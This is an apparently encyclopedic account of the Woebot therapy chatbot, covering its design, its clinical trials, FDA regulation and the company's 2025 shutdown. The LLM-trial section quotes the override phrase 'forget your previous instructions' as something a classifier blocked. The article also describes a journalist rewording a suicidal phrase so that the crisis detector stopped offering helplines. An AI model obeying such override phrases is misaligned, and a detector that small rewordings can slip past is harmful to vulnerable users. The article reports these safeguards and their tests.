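# The 2025 closure of the Woebot therapy chatbot

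## How Woebot worked and which US rules covered it

Woebot was a mental-health chatbot that exchanged text messages with people about anxiety, low mood and everyday problems. It taught them exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talk therapy in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its maker, Woebot Health of San Francisco, retired the app on June 30, 2025. Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software.

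Darcy, a psychologist and former software developer, did research at Stanford University before starting the company. Woebot went live on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Apps for iPhone and Android followed, and by September 2024 the company counted 1.5 million people who had used Woebot. In its later years, the app was available only through an employer's benefit plan or a health care professional, as CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* explained.

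### A conversation, step by step

Each conversation opened with a question about the user's mood, which they could answer with a word or an emoji. The app then invited them to describe a problem in their own words. A classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, compared the message with a list of problems such as poor sleep, money worries and relationships, and could pick more than one. In an example from Woebot Health (2024), a user typed "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me." The classifier picked stress or anxiety as well as a relationship problem, and Woebot displayed both and asked whether that sounded right. Other classifiers rated the user's mood on a scale or detected messages that didn't respond to the last prompt, so that the app could steer the conversation back.

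The chosen category led to a branch of a decision tree, a map of messages with rules for which one comes next. Woebot was a rules-based chatbot, meaning that staff wrote all its messages in advance and software chose among them according to what the user typed. CBS News reported that its writers revised questions and answers in weekly video meetings and that programmers turned the results into code. Clinicians reviewed the messages before release.

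*Woebot, your behavioral health copilot*, from Woebot Health, includes a guide for people trying out the app, which follows an invented user named Andre through a cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) exercise. Andre reports feeling anxious and types that he is nervous about a meeting on Thursday. He accepts Woebot's offer to work on the problem, and the app asks for the thoughts behind his anxiety. He writes, "I'm a total failure and everyone here knows it." Next he labels the thought's distortion, or habitual error of reasoning. A CBT therapist might call this one all-or-nothing thinking, because it turns a bad week into total failure, and mind reading, because Andre doesn't know what everyone else thinks. Finally he rewrites the thought, perhaps as "I'm behind on one project, and nobody has told me my work is poor." The software could not compose its own sentences, so the new thought had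 to come from Andre. A session usually took five to ten minutes.

### Detecting concerning language

One of the classifiers checked for signs that a user might be in danger. According to Woebot Health's *Instructions for Use* (2024) for the teenage version, when the classifier found such signs, Woebot asked whether the user wanted a list of emergency phone numbers and suicide hotlines, then offered tools for handling upsetting emotions. The user could decline the list or open it at any time from a menu.

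No human watched the conversations in real time. Staff might read transcripts later, but the company did not use flagged messages to manage crises. It told users that Woebot was not a crisis service and that anyone with suicidal thoughts should call 988, the US crisis line, or go to an emergency room.

CBS News' medical correspondent, Jon LaPook, tested the detector while posing as a depressed parent whose child would soon leave home. He wrote that he could do nothing about it now and would "jump that bridge," rather than cross it, when he came to it. Woebot offered him specialized helplines. When he typed the bridge phrase without saying he could do nothing, it offered none. The detector evidently weighed more than single keywords, but a small change in wording was enough to keep it from offering helplines. A reviewer for the American Psychiatric Association who examined the app in December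 2019 had also found a safety response in place but noted some questions about how the crisis features worked.

### The contrast with large language models

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and composes new replies by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. Products built on LLMs are also called generative AI. Woebot's clinicians could read every possible reply before users did because the list was finite, which nobody can do with an LLM. Woebot Health gave this as a main reason for calling rules-based systems better suited to health care. An LLM may present made-up information as certain or tell a user that they are a bad person. A rules-based chatbot can do this only if a writer has put the line there.

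The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped design the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa as a closed system that could give only advice its programmers had anticipated. Tessa later suggested that a woman with a history of an eating disorder cut calories, and the National Eating Disorders Association took it down. Fitzsimmons-Craft told CBS News that her best guess was that the technology company running Tessa had added generative features. The company did not answer the broadcaster's questions.

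Woebot's script was finite, and users ran into its limits. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first trial of Woebot. When asked for the worst thing about the bot, ten participants complained that it misunderstood them or got confused by unexpected answers, and four reported conversations that looped.

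*AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) described how the company used LLMs to sort what users typed but replied only with text written by people. The company made an exception for research studies, including a trial it had just begun, where it allowed LLMs to write replies.

### Evidence of benefit

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through social media at a US university, all of whom said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. A computer randomly assigned 34 to two weeks of Woebot and 36 to a National Institute of Mental Health ebook on depression in college students. Participants knew which one they had. The Woebot group checked in about 12 times on average.

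The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 on which higher is worse. After two weeks the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the ebook group 13.7. The difference was statistically significant and moderate in size (Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.44), though both averages were still in the range for moderate depression. Among people who finished the study, anxiety improved by similar amounts in both groups. Oddly for a product meant to lift mood, by far the largest change in the Woebot group was in restlessness or slowed movement, while scores on the question about feeling down barely changed.

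This result should be treated with caution. Dropout was 31% in the ebook group against 9% in the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing scores. They followed the students for only about two weeks and could not tell how many had opened the ebook. The ebook contained no CBT, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the CBT material in it. A CBT workbook might have done as well as Woebot. One of the three authors was also the founder of the company behind Woebot.

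Later studies tested Woebot with a wider range of people but did less to strengthen the evidence that it worked. *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes* (2024) describes tests of versions of Woebot with adults who had substance-use problems, adolescents and women after childbirth. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a 2025 review, includes a trial in which Woebot did no worse against depression over four weeks than a CBT group led by a clinician. It also includes a pilot that found a large advantage over a waiting list (*d* = 0.98). The review found no significance tests reported for either trial, and a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing new.

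Some of the company's marketing relied on weaker study designs. Its brochure drew on an eight-week trial with no comparison group, which cannot show how many people would have recovered anyway. It also advertised a "human-level bond" with users within three to five days, citing a survey of 36,070 users. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, which reports the survey, covers periods when about 177,000 people registered, so roughly one in five is in the data. Those who had already given up on the app were presumably the least likely to reply.

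Gallagher and Srinivasan called the company's LLM study its 18th randomized controlled trial. In the App Store, Woebot Health described 18 trials that ranged from "rapid learning pilots" to full clinical ones. The App Store description is safer to rely on. Together, the studies make it plausible that Woebot eased depressive symptoms over a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about lasting benefit or about people with severe illness.

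### How the FDA sorts mental-health software

Whether the FDA regulates an app depends largely on its intended use. Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The company's claims are the most obvious evidence of intent, but FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) adds that the product's design and distribution also count, so a company cannot always avoid regulation by wording its claims carefully. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, sorted mental-health apps into three groups by risk.

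General wellness products support healthy living without claiming to treat a disease, and the FDA does not regulate them as medical devices if they are low-risk. Guerrieri's example is an app with daily motivational tips for reducing stress. The FDA's current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), replaced the 2019 edition that was in force when Woebot closed. Under the current guidance, a claim to "manage stress" counts as general wellness, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder does not. A general wellness claim can sometimes name a condition. For example, a company may advertise that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety.

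Under enforcement discretion, the FDA could regulate a class of products but chooses not to enforce some requirements because the risk is low. The agency's list of examples includes software that gives people diagnosed with depression or anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to keep up their coping skills. The software may coach patients, but it must not provide specific treatment.

Software that delivers therapy for a psychiatric disorder falls under full oversight. The relevant rule, 21 CFR 882.5801 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*), covers prescription-only software that provides behavioral therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The maker must supply clinical data showing that the therapy works as the software delivers it. The label must warn that the product is not a stand-alone therapy or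 a substitute for medication.

Andre's exercise could fall into any of these groups without a change to its code. If the company sells it as a way to manage stress at work, that is a general wellness claim and needs no FDA review. If the company offers it to people with diagnosed depression as daily practice for skills they already have, it looks much like the "Skill of the Day," and the FDA would probably exercise enforcement discretion. If the company claims that the exercise treats depression, the exercise is a regulated device, and the company needs clinical data and the FDA's permission before selling it.

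The general Woebot app stayed within the lightly regulated category, though close to its limits. Woebot Health described the teenage version as a "general wellness or support tool" that the FDA had not evaluated, and warned users not to rely on it to treat psychiatric conditions. In the same document, the company offered help with managing "mood and anxiety symptoms," which is closer to medical language than stress at work is. The company also had research versions named Woebot for Mood and Anxiety, which it labeled investigational medical devices.

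### Routes to authorization

A company that wants to make a treatment claim usually needs marketing authorization, the FDA's permission to sell a device for a stated medical use. There are three main routes:

- **Clearance**, also known as 510(k), is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo classification** is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such predecessor. Later products can then use the new device as their point of comparison.
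- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices, which must prove their safety and effectiveness independently.

Clinical evidence is the hard part for mental-health products because people in behavioral-health studies often improve on a placebo. The FDA therefore expects trials that typically compare the product with a sham or active control matching it in everything except the therapy, with participants unaware of which one they have. The 2017 Woebot trial fell far short of that standard, which it was not designed to meet, because it used an ebook as the control and the students knew which one they had.

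The FDA has authorized some products under 882.5801, including Rejoyn for major depressive disorder, Daylight for generalized anxiety disorder and MamaLift Plus for postpartum depression (FDA, 2025). But as of November 2025 it had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices of any kind. None of them used AI, although the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices for other medical uses.

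In 2021 the FDA granted Breakthrough Device designation to WB001, Woebot Health's investigational prescription program for postpartum depression. The designation gives the maker of a promising device more contact with the FDA and priority review, but does not authorize its sale.

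## Woebot's attempt to win FDA authorization, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, Woebot Health developed WB001, its program for postpartum depression, as a prescription treatment for the FDA to review. During the same period, it offered the Woebot app, which it described as a wellness tool, without FDA review. Neither product won marketing authorization.

### The FDA's pandemic policy

On April 14, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA announced enforcement discretion for software that treats psychiatric disorders. The agency wanted to make such products available to more people while reducing their exposure to the virus, according to Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020). A company could now sell a treatment app without first submitting a 510(k) application, the journalist Dave Muoio reported at the time. The policy covered some non-prescription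 products, according to Goodwin's *FDA’s COVID-19 Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Devices for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* (2020), and was to last as long as the public health emergency.

The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) kept the policy in force for 180 days after the emergency, which ended on May 11, 2023. Companies had until early November to apply for clearance, drop their treatment claims or withdraw their products.

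In *Google and IBM ramp up on AI, making claims less painful*, Aguilar (2023) described two companies that had used the policy. Big Health had marketed its existing anxiety and insomnia apps more openly as treatments, and Limbix had released an app for adolescent depression on preliminary evidence. Aguilar did not mention Woebot Health, which may not have needed the policy because its app was available before the pandemic and the company was testing WB001 in trials rather than selling it.

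### WB001 and its first trial

Postpartum depression is a major depressive episode that starts during pregnancy or within four weeks of delivery. It affects as many as one in five women who give birth. Woebot Health estimated that almost 60% of women with symptoms never receive a diagnosis, and that fewer than a quarter of those who screen positive get follow-up care. Athena Robinson, the company's chief clinical officer, argued in an interview published by Woebot Health that software suited these women because they could use it without arranging childcare. About 60% of existing users' conversations with Woebot were between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

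WB001 was an eight-week program on the patient's phone. It combined CBT with elements of interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on relationships and changes of role, such as becoming a parent. Patients took short lessons about life after giving birth and used tools such as thought challenging, the kind of exercise Andre did in the general app.

The first trial, registered as Woebot Health's *Pivotal Test* (NCT04576754), enrolled 83 women with mild to moderate postpartum depression and ran from November 2020 to August 2021. The comparison group used a sham app with educational material but no CBT or conversation, and the women did not know which group they were in. This design was much closer to what the FDA expects than that of the 2017 student study. The main measure was the women's score after eight weeks on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which a clinician fills in.

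The FDA granted WB001 its Breakthrough Device designation in May 2021, about a month before the last eight-week assessment in that trial, so the agency can't have based its decision on the full results. Robinson nevertheless called WB001 "clinically-validated" in the company's announcement, which also described it as investigational.

### The pivotal trial

In August 2022 Woebot Health hired Robbert Zusterzeel, a former FDA medical officer, expecting him to "accelerate the process toward clearance." A month later it registered its pivotal trial, the one meant to support an application to the FDA, as *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* (NCT05551195).

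Woebot planned to recruit women aged 22 to 45 at eight sites in five states. Half, chosen at random, would use WB001 for eight weeks, and the other half would use ED001, an educational control app. All would continue their usual care. The women, the investigators and the people scoring the women's depression would not know who had which app. The main measure was the change after eight weeks on a six-item version of the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 22, with higher scores meaning worse depression.

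The registry lists the trial's start date as November 16, 2022, but *Woebot happy to enroll first patient in postpartum depression trial* (Boyle, 2023) reported the first enrollment as recent news on February 8, 2023. The trial ended early, on May 10, 2023. The final registry entry lists an actual enrollment of seven people, far too few to show whether a treatment works.

The only reason Woebot Health gave in the registry for stopping the trial was "Internal company decision." That could mean a shortage of money, slow recruitment or a change of strategy. It is not evidence that the FDA stopped the trial.

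Recruitment was slow, at less than one woman per site in six months, and the entry rules probably made it harder. A woman had to be within 92 days of giving birth, and her usual care from a clinician had to have been stable or regularly scheduled for at least four weeks. According to the company's figures, most women who screen positive get no follow-up care, so the trial excluded many of the people WB001 was meant to reach. Participants also had to attend the first visit in person.

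The company probably had little choice about the requirement for existing care, because the FDA's rule for this kind of software covers products used alongside clinician-supervised treatment. Such a trial was still possible, since a competitor completed one for its own postpartum program, as Dixit, Malladi and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the Efficacy of MamaLift Plus Digital Therapeutic Mobile App*.

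### A trial of a related postpartum program

Researchers at Scripps tested a related investigational product, Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety, with people who had given birth in the previous three months. They recruited 267 people through PowerMom, an online platform for maternal health research, and randomly assigned 144 to the program and 123 to a waiting list. Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026), including Robinson, reported the results in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* almost a year after the app closed.

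Participants liked the program, but the median user opened it on only nine days over the eight weeks. Among those who started with raised depression scores, the program group ended with slightly lower depression scores than the waiting-list group (*d* = -0.16). The difference was about a sixth of a standard deviation, below the 0.2 usually considered a small effect.

The advantage was small, and it was only over a waiting list, which is a weak comparison. But the Scripps trial doesn't establish how WB001 would have done, because it was open to people without a diagnosis of postpartum depression and tested a different product.

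### From an open app to access codes

In spring 2023, while the pivotal trial was still under way, Woebot Health withdrew its app from the UK. GroceryAid, a charity for grocery workers, told its users they would lose access on March 31. GroceryAid's *Woebot Update* attributed the decision to a change in Woebot Health's "business focus". Racing Welfare (2023), a charity for people who work in British horse racing, had offered the app since 2020 and gave April 24 as the last day. Users could download their side of the conversations before the company deleted their data on May 1.

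The withdrawal and the end of the trial came within about six weeks of each other, so a wider change of plan at the company is plausible, though neither charity mentioned WB001.

Open access in the United States lasted somewhat longer. In a review dated April 25, 2023, the Mozilla Foundation still described people downloading Woebot and starting to chat. Later the company admitted new US users only if they were in a study or had an access code from a health care provider, employer or other partner. Woebot Health explained in *Working on yourself, made easier* that people had the best experience when a health care provider supervised their use.

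The restriction also suited the company's business. Woebot Health sold Woebot to organizations by subscription, according to its *Provider Woebot For Adults Informational Booklet* (2024), and the download was free. The booklet promoted Woebot as "an automated support multiplier for clinicians" and reported that 76% of patients' use fell outside normal support hours.

After the change, users' access could depend on a partner's contract. When a partner's program ended, users got at least seven days' notice and then lost the chats, journaling prompts and mood tracking. They could not pay to continue, because the company did not sell individual subscriptions.

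### How the company described the app in 2024

Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Instructions for Use* (2024), written for clinicians, gives the CBT app the same wellness label as the teenage version and the same warning against relying on it to treat psychiatric conditions. To fit the wellness category, the company offered help with the everyday experiences of "anxious feelings and stress" and "sadness and low mood," and avoided promising to treat anxiety disorders or depression.

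The descriptions of the two products differed more than their methods did:

| | WB001 | Woebot for Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Reduce symptoms of postpartum depression | Help adults manage mood and anxiety symptoms |
| Methods | CBT and interpersonal psychotherapy | Elements of CBT, interpersonal psychotherapy and dialectical behavioral therapy, a related therapy that teaches emotional skills |
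| How people got it | In trials, with prescription sales planned | With an access code |
| FDA status | Breakthrough Device designation, no authorization | Not evaluated, cleared or approved |

Some of the suggested uses were close to medical care. Clinicians could offer Woebot to patients who had screened positive and were waiting for an evaluation, to patients in psychotherapy or drug treatment, or as part of a follow-up plan. The app could also give patients questionnaires to help clinicians track their progress. Since how a product is distributed counts as evidence of its intended use, the FDA could have asked whether an app that clinics gave to patients was for general wellness. The company's protection was that it presented Woebot only as an addition to treatment.

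The company told clinicians that it had not yet extensively tested the adult app for adverse events and had not established a benefit for people with additional psychiatric diagnoses.

The company also offered Woebot for Maternal Health, which required an access code. It reached the market without FDA review and not as the prescription treatment the company had planned.

### Testing a version built on an LLM

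Meanwhile, the company had begun to test whether an LLM could write some of Woebot's replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues reported on a two-week trial of 160 adults, recruited in October 2023, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. A contractor randomly assigned 81 to a version with an LLM and 79 to a rules-based version with the same few features, mainly an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. The paper came out in May 2025, about a month before the app closed.

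Users never exchanged messages with the LLM directly, because software checked everything that went in or out. In one conversation, a user wrote that the day had been stressful and then, when asked how they felt, "I'm depressed." A message like that went through these steps:

1. A classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent attempt to do so. If it had found one, the software would have withheld the message from the LLM and offered a list of helplines. "I'm depressed" expresses distress but no such intention.
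2. A second classifier checked that the message was on topic. It let typing errors through but caught gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions," and the app then steered the user back to the conversation.
3. The software placed the message in a prompt, the text an LLM responds to, along with rules that clinicians had helped to write. The LLM was not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
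4. A filter supplied by Microsoft, which hosted the LLM, screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content such as hate or self-harm.
5. The software checked that the reply had the right format and contained no word from a banned list.

The user was then asked whether the stress of the day had left them feeling down. They answered, "pretty much."

The trial measured empathy by how often users confirmed that Woebot had understood their problem. They did so in 286 of 292 cases (98%) with the LLM version and 178 of 258 (69%) with the rules-based version. This is a large improvement on a weakness that users had complained about since the first trial. But the measure is narrow, because the LLM could restate a problem in nearly the user's own words, and people readily agree with a paraphrase of what they have just written.

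Better understanding did not raise user satisfaction, which averaged 23.5 out of 32 with the LLM and 24 without it. Both groups reported the same bond with Woebot at the end. The LLM group averaged fewer sessions (10.7 against 12.7) but used the app on slightly more days.

Participants' expectations about AI probably don't explain these results. In the LLM group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the other group. If everyone had to choose one of the two, about two-thirds of each group thought they were using the LLM, so their guesses were almost unrelated to which version they actually had.

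Two members of the study team reviewed each of the LLM's 2,207 replies and found none that broke the four rules. There were no serious adverse events. The first classifier flagged possibly concerning language at least once from 30 of the 160 participants, even though the trial had excluded anyone with a current suicide plan or a suicide attempt in the past year. An LLM product for the public would have to handle such messages routinely.

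Finding no failures in 2,207 replies doesn't rule out rare ones. If each reply carried the same independent risk, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 740 at 95% confidence, or more than 1,300 failures per million replies.

A reply could also follow all four rules and still be bad. When a user wrote only that they were "hungover," the LLM replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The reviewers marked this undesirable but passed it, because it gave no advice or diagnosis and was not offensive or off topic. A clinician reading a script in advance would probably have cut the line, particularly because some Woebot users wanted help with substance use.

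The trial was exploratory. Campellone and colleagues did not design it to detect differences between the versions, reported only descriptive statistics, and did not test whether either version relieved depression or anxiety. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the trial and kept the data confidential. Most of the replies came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete, so the failure rate can't be applied to a current LLM. The layers of checks are of more lasting use because other developers can copy and retest them.

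Woebot Health did not sell the LLM version. In a 2023 update on its work with LLMs, it reported getting the best results when it used LLMs to interpret users' messages and had people write the replies. A year after the trial, the company's sales booklet still described Woebot as rules-based.

### The regulatory strategy in 2024

Woebot Health remained interested in FDA clearance after the pivotal trial ended. *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, a Digital Medicine Society case study from about 2024, describes a plan for products ranging from general wellness to FDA-cleared treatments. The company said it was in contact with the FDA and had a certified quality management system of the kind medical-device makers use. It was also discussing "novel pathways" with regulators, because meeting people's needs might require products that were both widely accessible and cleared.

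Under the existing prescription-only rule, a company that won authorization still could not sell directly to the public. Woebot Health had once offered its app to anyone with a phone, but only without claiming that it treated illness.

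## The 2025 closure, its stated reasons and the reactions

In April 2025 Woebot Health told users by email that it would retire the app on June 30. HLTH reported the news on April 28, citing the trade publication Behavioral Health Business. When Refractor's *Therapy shock* covered the coming closure, the company had not yet made a public statement, so outsiders could only guess at the reason. Darcy explained the decision to Aguilar of the health news outlet STAT in early July, just after the app closed.

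### Users' chats and accounts

Users had about two months' notice of the closure, far more than the seven days Woebot Health guaranteed when a partner's program ended. They could download their conversation history only until June 30, the app's last day, so anyone who overlooked the email notice probably lost their chats. The company promised to anonymize all account data after July 31 and later confirmed that users could no longer open their old accounts.

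Anonymizing data means removing the details that identify people. The company can keep the rest, whereas in 2023 it had promised to delete UK users' data. Chats are also hard to anonymize well. If a user had told Woebot about her divorce and her job as the only night nurse at a small-town clinic, a colleague could recognize her from the text even without her name and email address.

### An app that organizations already supplied

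Woebot Health had moved to selling through organizations well before 2025, and the app it retired that year was the one those organizations supplied. Some product directories wrongly suggest that Woebot closed to consumers in June 2025 but continued for organizations. IntuitionLabs, for example, lists the direct-to-consumer app as shut down and access as restricted to enterprise partners and patients.

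HLTH describes several of these deals. In 2023 the company joined the payroll software provider PayrollPlans and the virtual clinic Curai Health in offering a health benefit to small and midsize businesses. Later that year it began a three-year partnership with Akron Children's, a pediatric health system in Ohio. Clinicians in three rural communities recommended Woebot to teenagers who showed signs of depression or anxiety at their annual checkups. The partnership would have run into 2026, so the closure apparently cut it short. In 2024 Virtua Health, a New Jersey care provider, started offering the adult version to patients who were waiting for an appointment or already seeing a therapist.

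Eight months before the app closed, Woebot Health was still offering health plans a monthly subscription for adults and teenagers in its *Payer Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024). The booklet advertised a 43% activation rate at Virtua, against an average of about 18% for digital behavioral-health tools. Activation usually means that a patient has started using a tool, so the figure doesn't show how long patients continued or whether Virtua saved money. By then, the app had no open consumer version, and new users needed an access code from a partner.

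### Darcy's two reasons

Darcy told Aguilar that the app shut down because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Those requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. Once it did, it also lacked FDA guidance on how to test and validate products built on LLMs. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy argued more broadly that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

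The lack of guidance was an obstacle, as the company's LLM trial illustrates. Reviewers read 2,207 replies and found none that broke the rules, but the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 740. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 reply in 10,000 breaks a rule, they would have to read about 30,000 replies without finding a failure, since the number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A startup could not know whether the FDA would require 1 in 10,000 or something stricter, or whether it would have to start again each time it replaced the model with a newer one.

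But neither reason directly explains why the company closed its existing app. Woebot for Adults was a wellness product without marketing authorization, and people wrote all its replies. There is no public sign that the FDA objected to it. WB001, the postpartum program, did need authorization, but the company had ended that program's pivotal trial two years earlier.

Darcy's explanation makes more sense if the app was meant to lead to other products. In 2024 the company still planned a range that included FDA-cleared treatments. If Darcy had concluded that those treatments were unattainable, the app would have had to support itself on wellness subscriptions alone.

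The company survived. According to Aguilar, nine people were working on something new, and this time they intended to avoid the FDA. That is consistent with Darcy's complaint, but the old app had also reached its users without FDA review, so avoiding the agency can't be the only change the company expected to make.

### Competitors that won clearance

The FDA cleared CBT software from other companies in the year or so before Woebot closed. It cleared Rejoyn for major depressive disorder on March 30, 2024; MamaLift Plus for postpartum depression on April 22; and Big Health's Daylight for generalized anxiety disorder on August 30. All three went through the 510(k) pathway.

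The pivotal trials of WB001, MamaLift Plus and Rejoyn had similar aims but very different enrollment:

| | WB001 | MamaLift Plus | Rejoyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Postpartum depression | Postpartum depression | Major depressive disorder in adults taking antidepressants |
| People enrolled | 7 | 141 | 386 |
| Treatment period | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Comparison | Educational app | Sham app without CBT | Memory exercise using shapes |
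| First visit | In person | Remote | Remote, or in person if the investigator chose |
| FDA outcome | No authorization | Cleared | Cleared |

MamaLift Plus is the closest comparison because it treats the same condition with similar methods. Its maker, Curio Digital Therapeutics, advertised the trial on social media and had a licensed professional confirm each woman's diagnosis. Dixit and colleagues reported that the trial recruited from April 18 to May 24, 2023, and enrolled nearly four women a day. Woebot Health ended its own trial midway through that period.

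Some of Woebot Health's difficulty therefore came from how it designed its trial. The FDA accepted Curio's remote study, so the agency evidently did not require an in-person first visit for this kind of product. The main entry criteria that Dixit and colleagues list also do not include a requirement, as Woebot Health's did, that a woman's existing care be stable or regularly scheduled for four weeks. The FDA cleared MamaLift Plus only for use alongside care from a clinician, but Curio did not have to limit its trial as Woebot Health did, so Woebot Health may have had more freedom over its entry rules than the wording of the FDA's regulation suggests.

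In Curio's trial, 86.3% of the MamaLift Plus group had improved by at least four points after eight weeks on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire about mood after childbirth, compared with 23.9% of the sham group. Participants with no later score counted as not having improved, a cautious way to handle missing data.

The evidence also had weaknesses. The women rated their own depression in the app, and most left the study before a professional could assess them again. The researchers worked for Curio. Innolitics' *MamaLift Plus*, which reproduces the FDA's letter and summary, says that Curio had planned to enroll 210 people but stopped at 141 to meet a deadline related to the FDA's review. The FDA still cleared the product, so a small set of CBT lessons could meet its standard.

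According to a database entry on the clearance, *K223515*, the review still took 517 days, which is unusually long. Counting back from the decision puts Curio's filing in November 2022, about five months before it began recruiting for its pivotal trial. The FDA probably asked for more evidence, in which case the 517 days include the time Curio took to collect it.

Rejoyn took more resources. Otsuka, a pharmaceutical company, screened 1,034 people to find the 386 it enrolled. The program combined short CBT lessons with a task in which patients remember the emotions on a series of faces. Otsuka filed its application in April 2023 and waited 11 months for clearance. Otsuka said the product had taken more than five years.

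Woebot might also have been harder to assess than its competitors. Rejoyn and MamaLift Plus lead patients through set lessons and exercises, while Woebot's classifiers had to interpret whatever a user typed, and a wrong interpretation could lead to the wrong exercise. The FDA could reasonably have asked for evidence on how often that happened. Still, the clearances are evidence that the FDA's requirements alone did not end WB001, since a company with a program for the same condition met them at the same time.

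### Whether clearance would have paid

The FDA's permission lets a company sell treatment software, but a clinician still has to prescribe it, and either an insurer or the patient has to pay for it. In May 2024, PsychiatryOnline's *Rejoyn* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether insurance would cover the Rejoyn app, or whether apps that went through FDA clearance would reach patients.

Otsuka launched Rejoyn at $200 for insurers and other payers, with a temporary price of $50 for patients who paid for themselves. It said it expected insurers to cover the app, but they had not yet agreed to. A company needs 50,000 paid prescriptions at $200 each to bring in $10 million, from which it must pay for sales staff, support and further trials.

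Several companies had already won authorization and then failed to build a business on it. Pear Therapeutics had three authorized products, for substance use, opioid use and insomnia, when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Akili, which made a prescription video game for children with ADHD, announced in September 2023 that it would give up prescriptions and sell directly to consumers. Better Therapeutics won authorization in July 2023 for an app that used CBT to treat type 2 diabetes, and laid off its staff the following March.

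Pear could not make enough money from its products to survive, but it had opened a regulatory route that later companies could follow. Otsuka compared Rejoyn with Pear's reSET to win clearance, and Curio compared MamaLift Plus with Pear's Somryst.

Pear's bankruptcy came a month before Woebot Health ended its pivotal trial. No public evidence connects the two events, but a board deciding whether to continue an expensive trial would have had good reason to notice the bankruptcy. These failures suggest that even a successful trial might not have saved the company's plan for WB001. They are weaker evidence about the general app, which Woebot Health sold by subscription rather than prescription.

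Woebot Health had raised $123 million, according to Refractor. That is about $82 for each of the 1.5 million people who had ever used Woebot. It was a lot for a company whose app was free to download, and investors would have expected a large business in return. HLTH lists rounds of $90 million in 2021 and $9.5 million in 2022, and none after that.

Woebot Health was a private company and did not have to publish its revenue, spending or remaining cash, so it is unknown how close it came to building a sustainable business. Without its subscription prices, number of paying customers and trial costs, it is impossible to tell whether the app was losing money or how much of any loss came from seeking authorization. The commercial explanation therefore rests mainly on what happened to similar companies.

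Competition from general-purpose chatbots may also have hurt Woebot. Refractor cited studies showing that people were turning to ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support. A reader, David Mordecai, commented that he and his girlfriend had been using Hume, another conversational AI, which wasn't designed for therapy but could be adapted to it. Users of these chatbots needed no access code. An employer or health plan might also hesitate to pay for a scripted chatbot if its members already used a more fluent one for free. But there are no figures on how many users or contracts Woebot lost this way, and in the company's own trial, users were about as satisfied with the scripted version as with the one built on an LLM.

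Darcy's account is probably true but incomplete, because whether a trial costs too much depends on what the product can earn afterward. By 2025, several companies had shown that an authorized mental-health app could earn very little.

### Reactions to the closure

Aguilar took Darcy's complaint about regulation seriously. He wrote that the closure showed how regulation had struggled to keep up with technology, but also how hard it was commercially to bring new kinds of treatment to market.

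Before Darcy gave her reasons, Refractor attributed the closure to the difficulty of providing effective mental-health services and dealing with safety online, citing unnamed industry experts. It also quoted researchers who had raised concerns in 2023 about replacing human experts, weak evidence and the security of users' data. These concerns applied to Woebot and other chatbots alike, but Darcy did not give a safety problem as a reason for closing Woebot.

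Two Refractor readers, neither of whom mentioned having used Woebot, were unsympathetic. One, posting as Grunchy, mocked Woebot's response to concerning language, writing that people who could not talk to other people would get information about how to talk to other people. The other, christopher, laughed at the company's assurances about privacy.

An anonymous essay, *the woebot obituary*, praised Woebot as a tool that people returned to and confided in. Many users did, though most participants in the Scripps postpartum trial used their version only occasionally.

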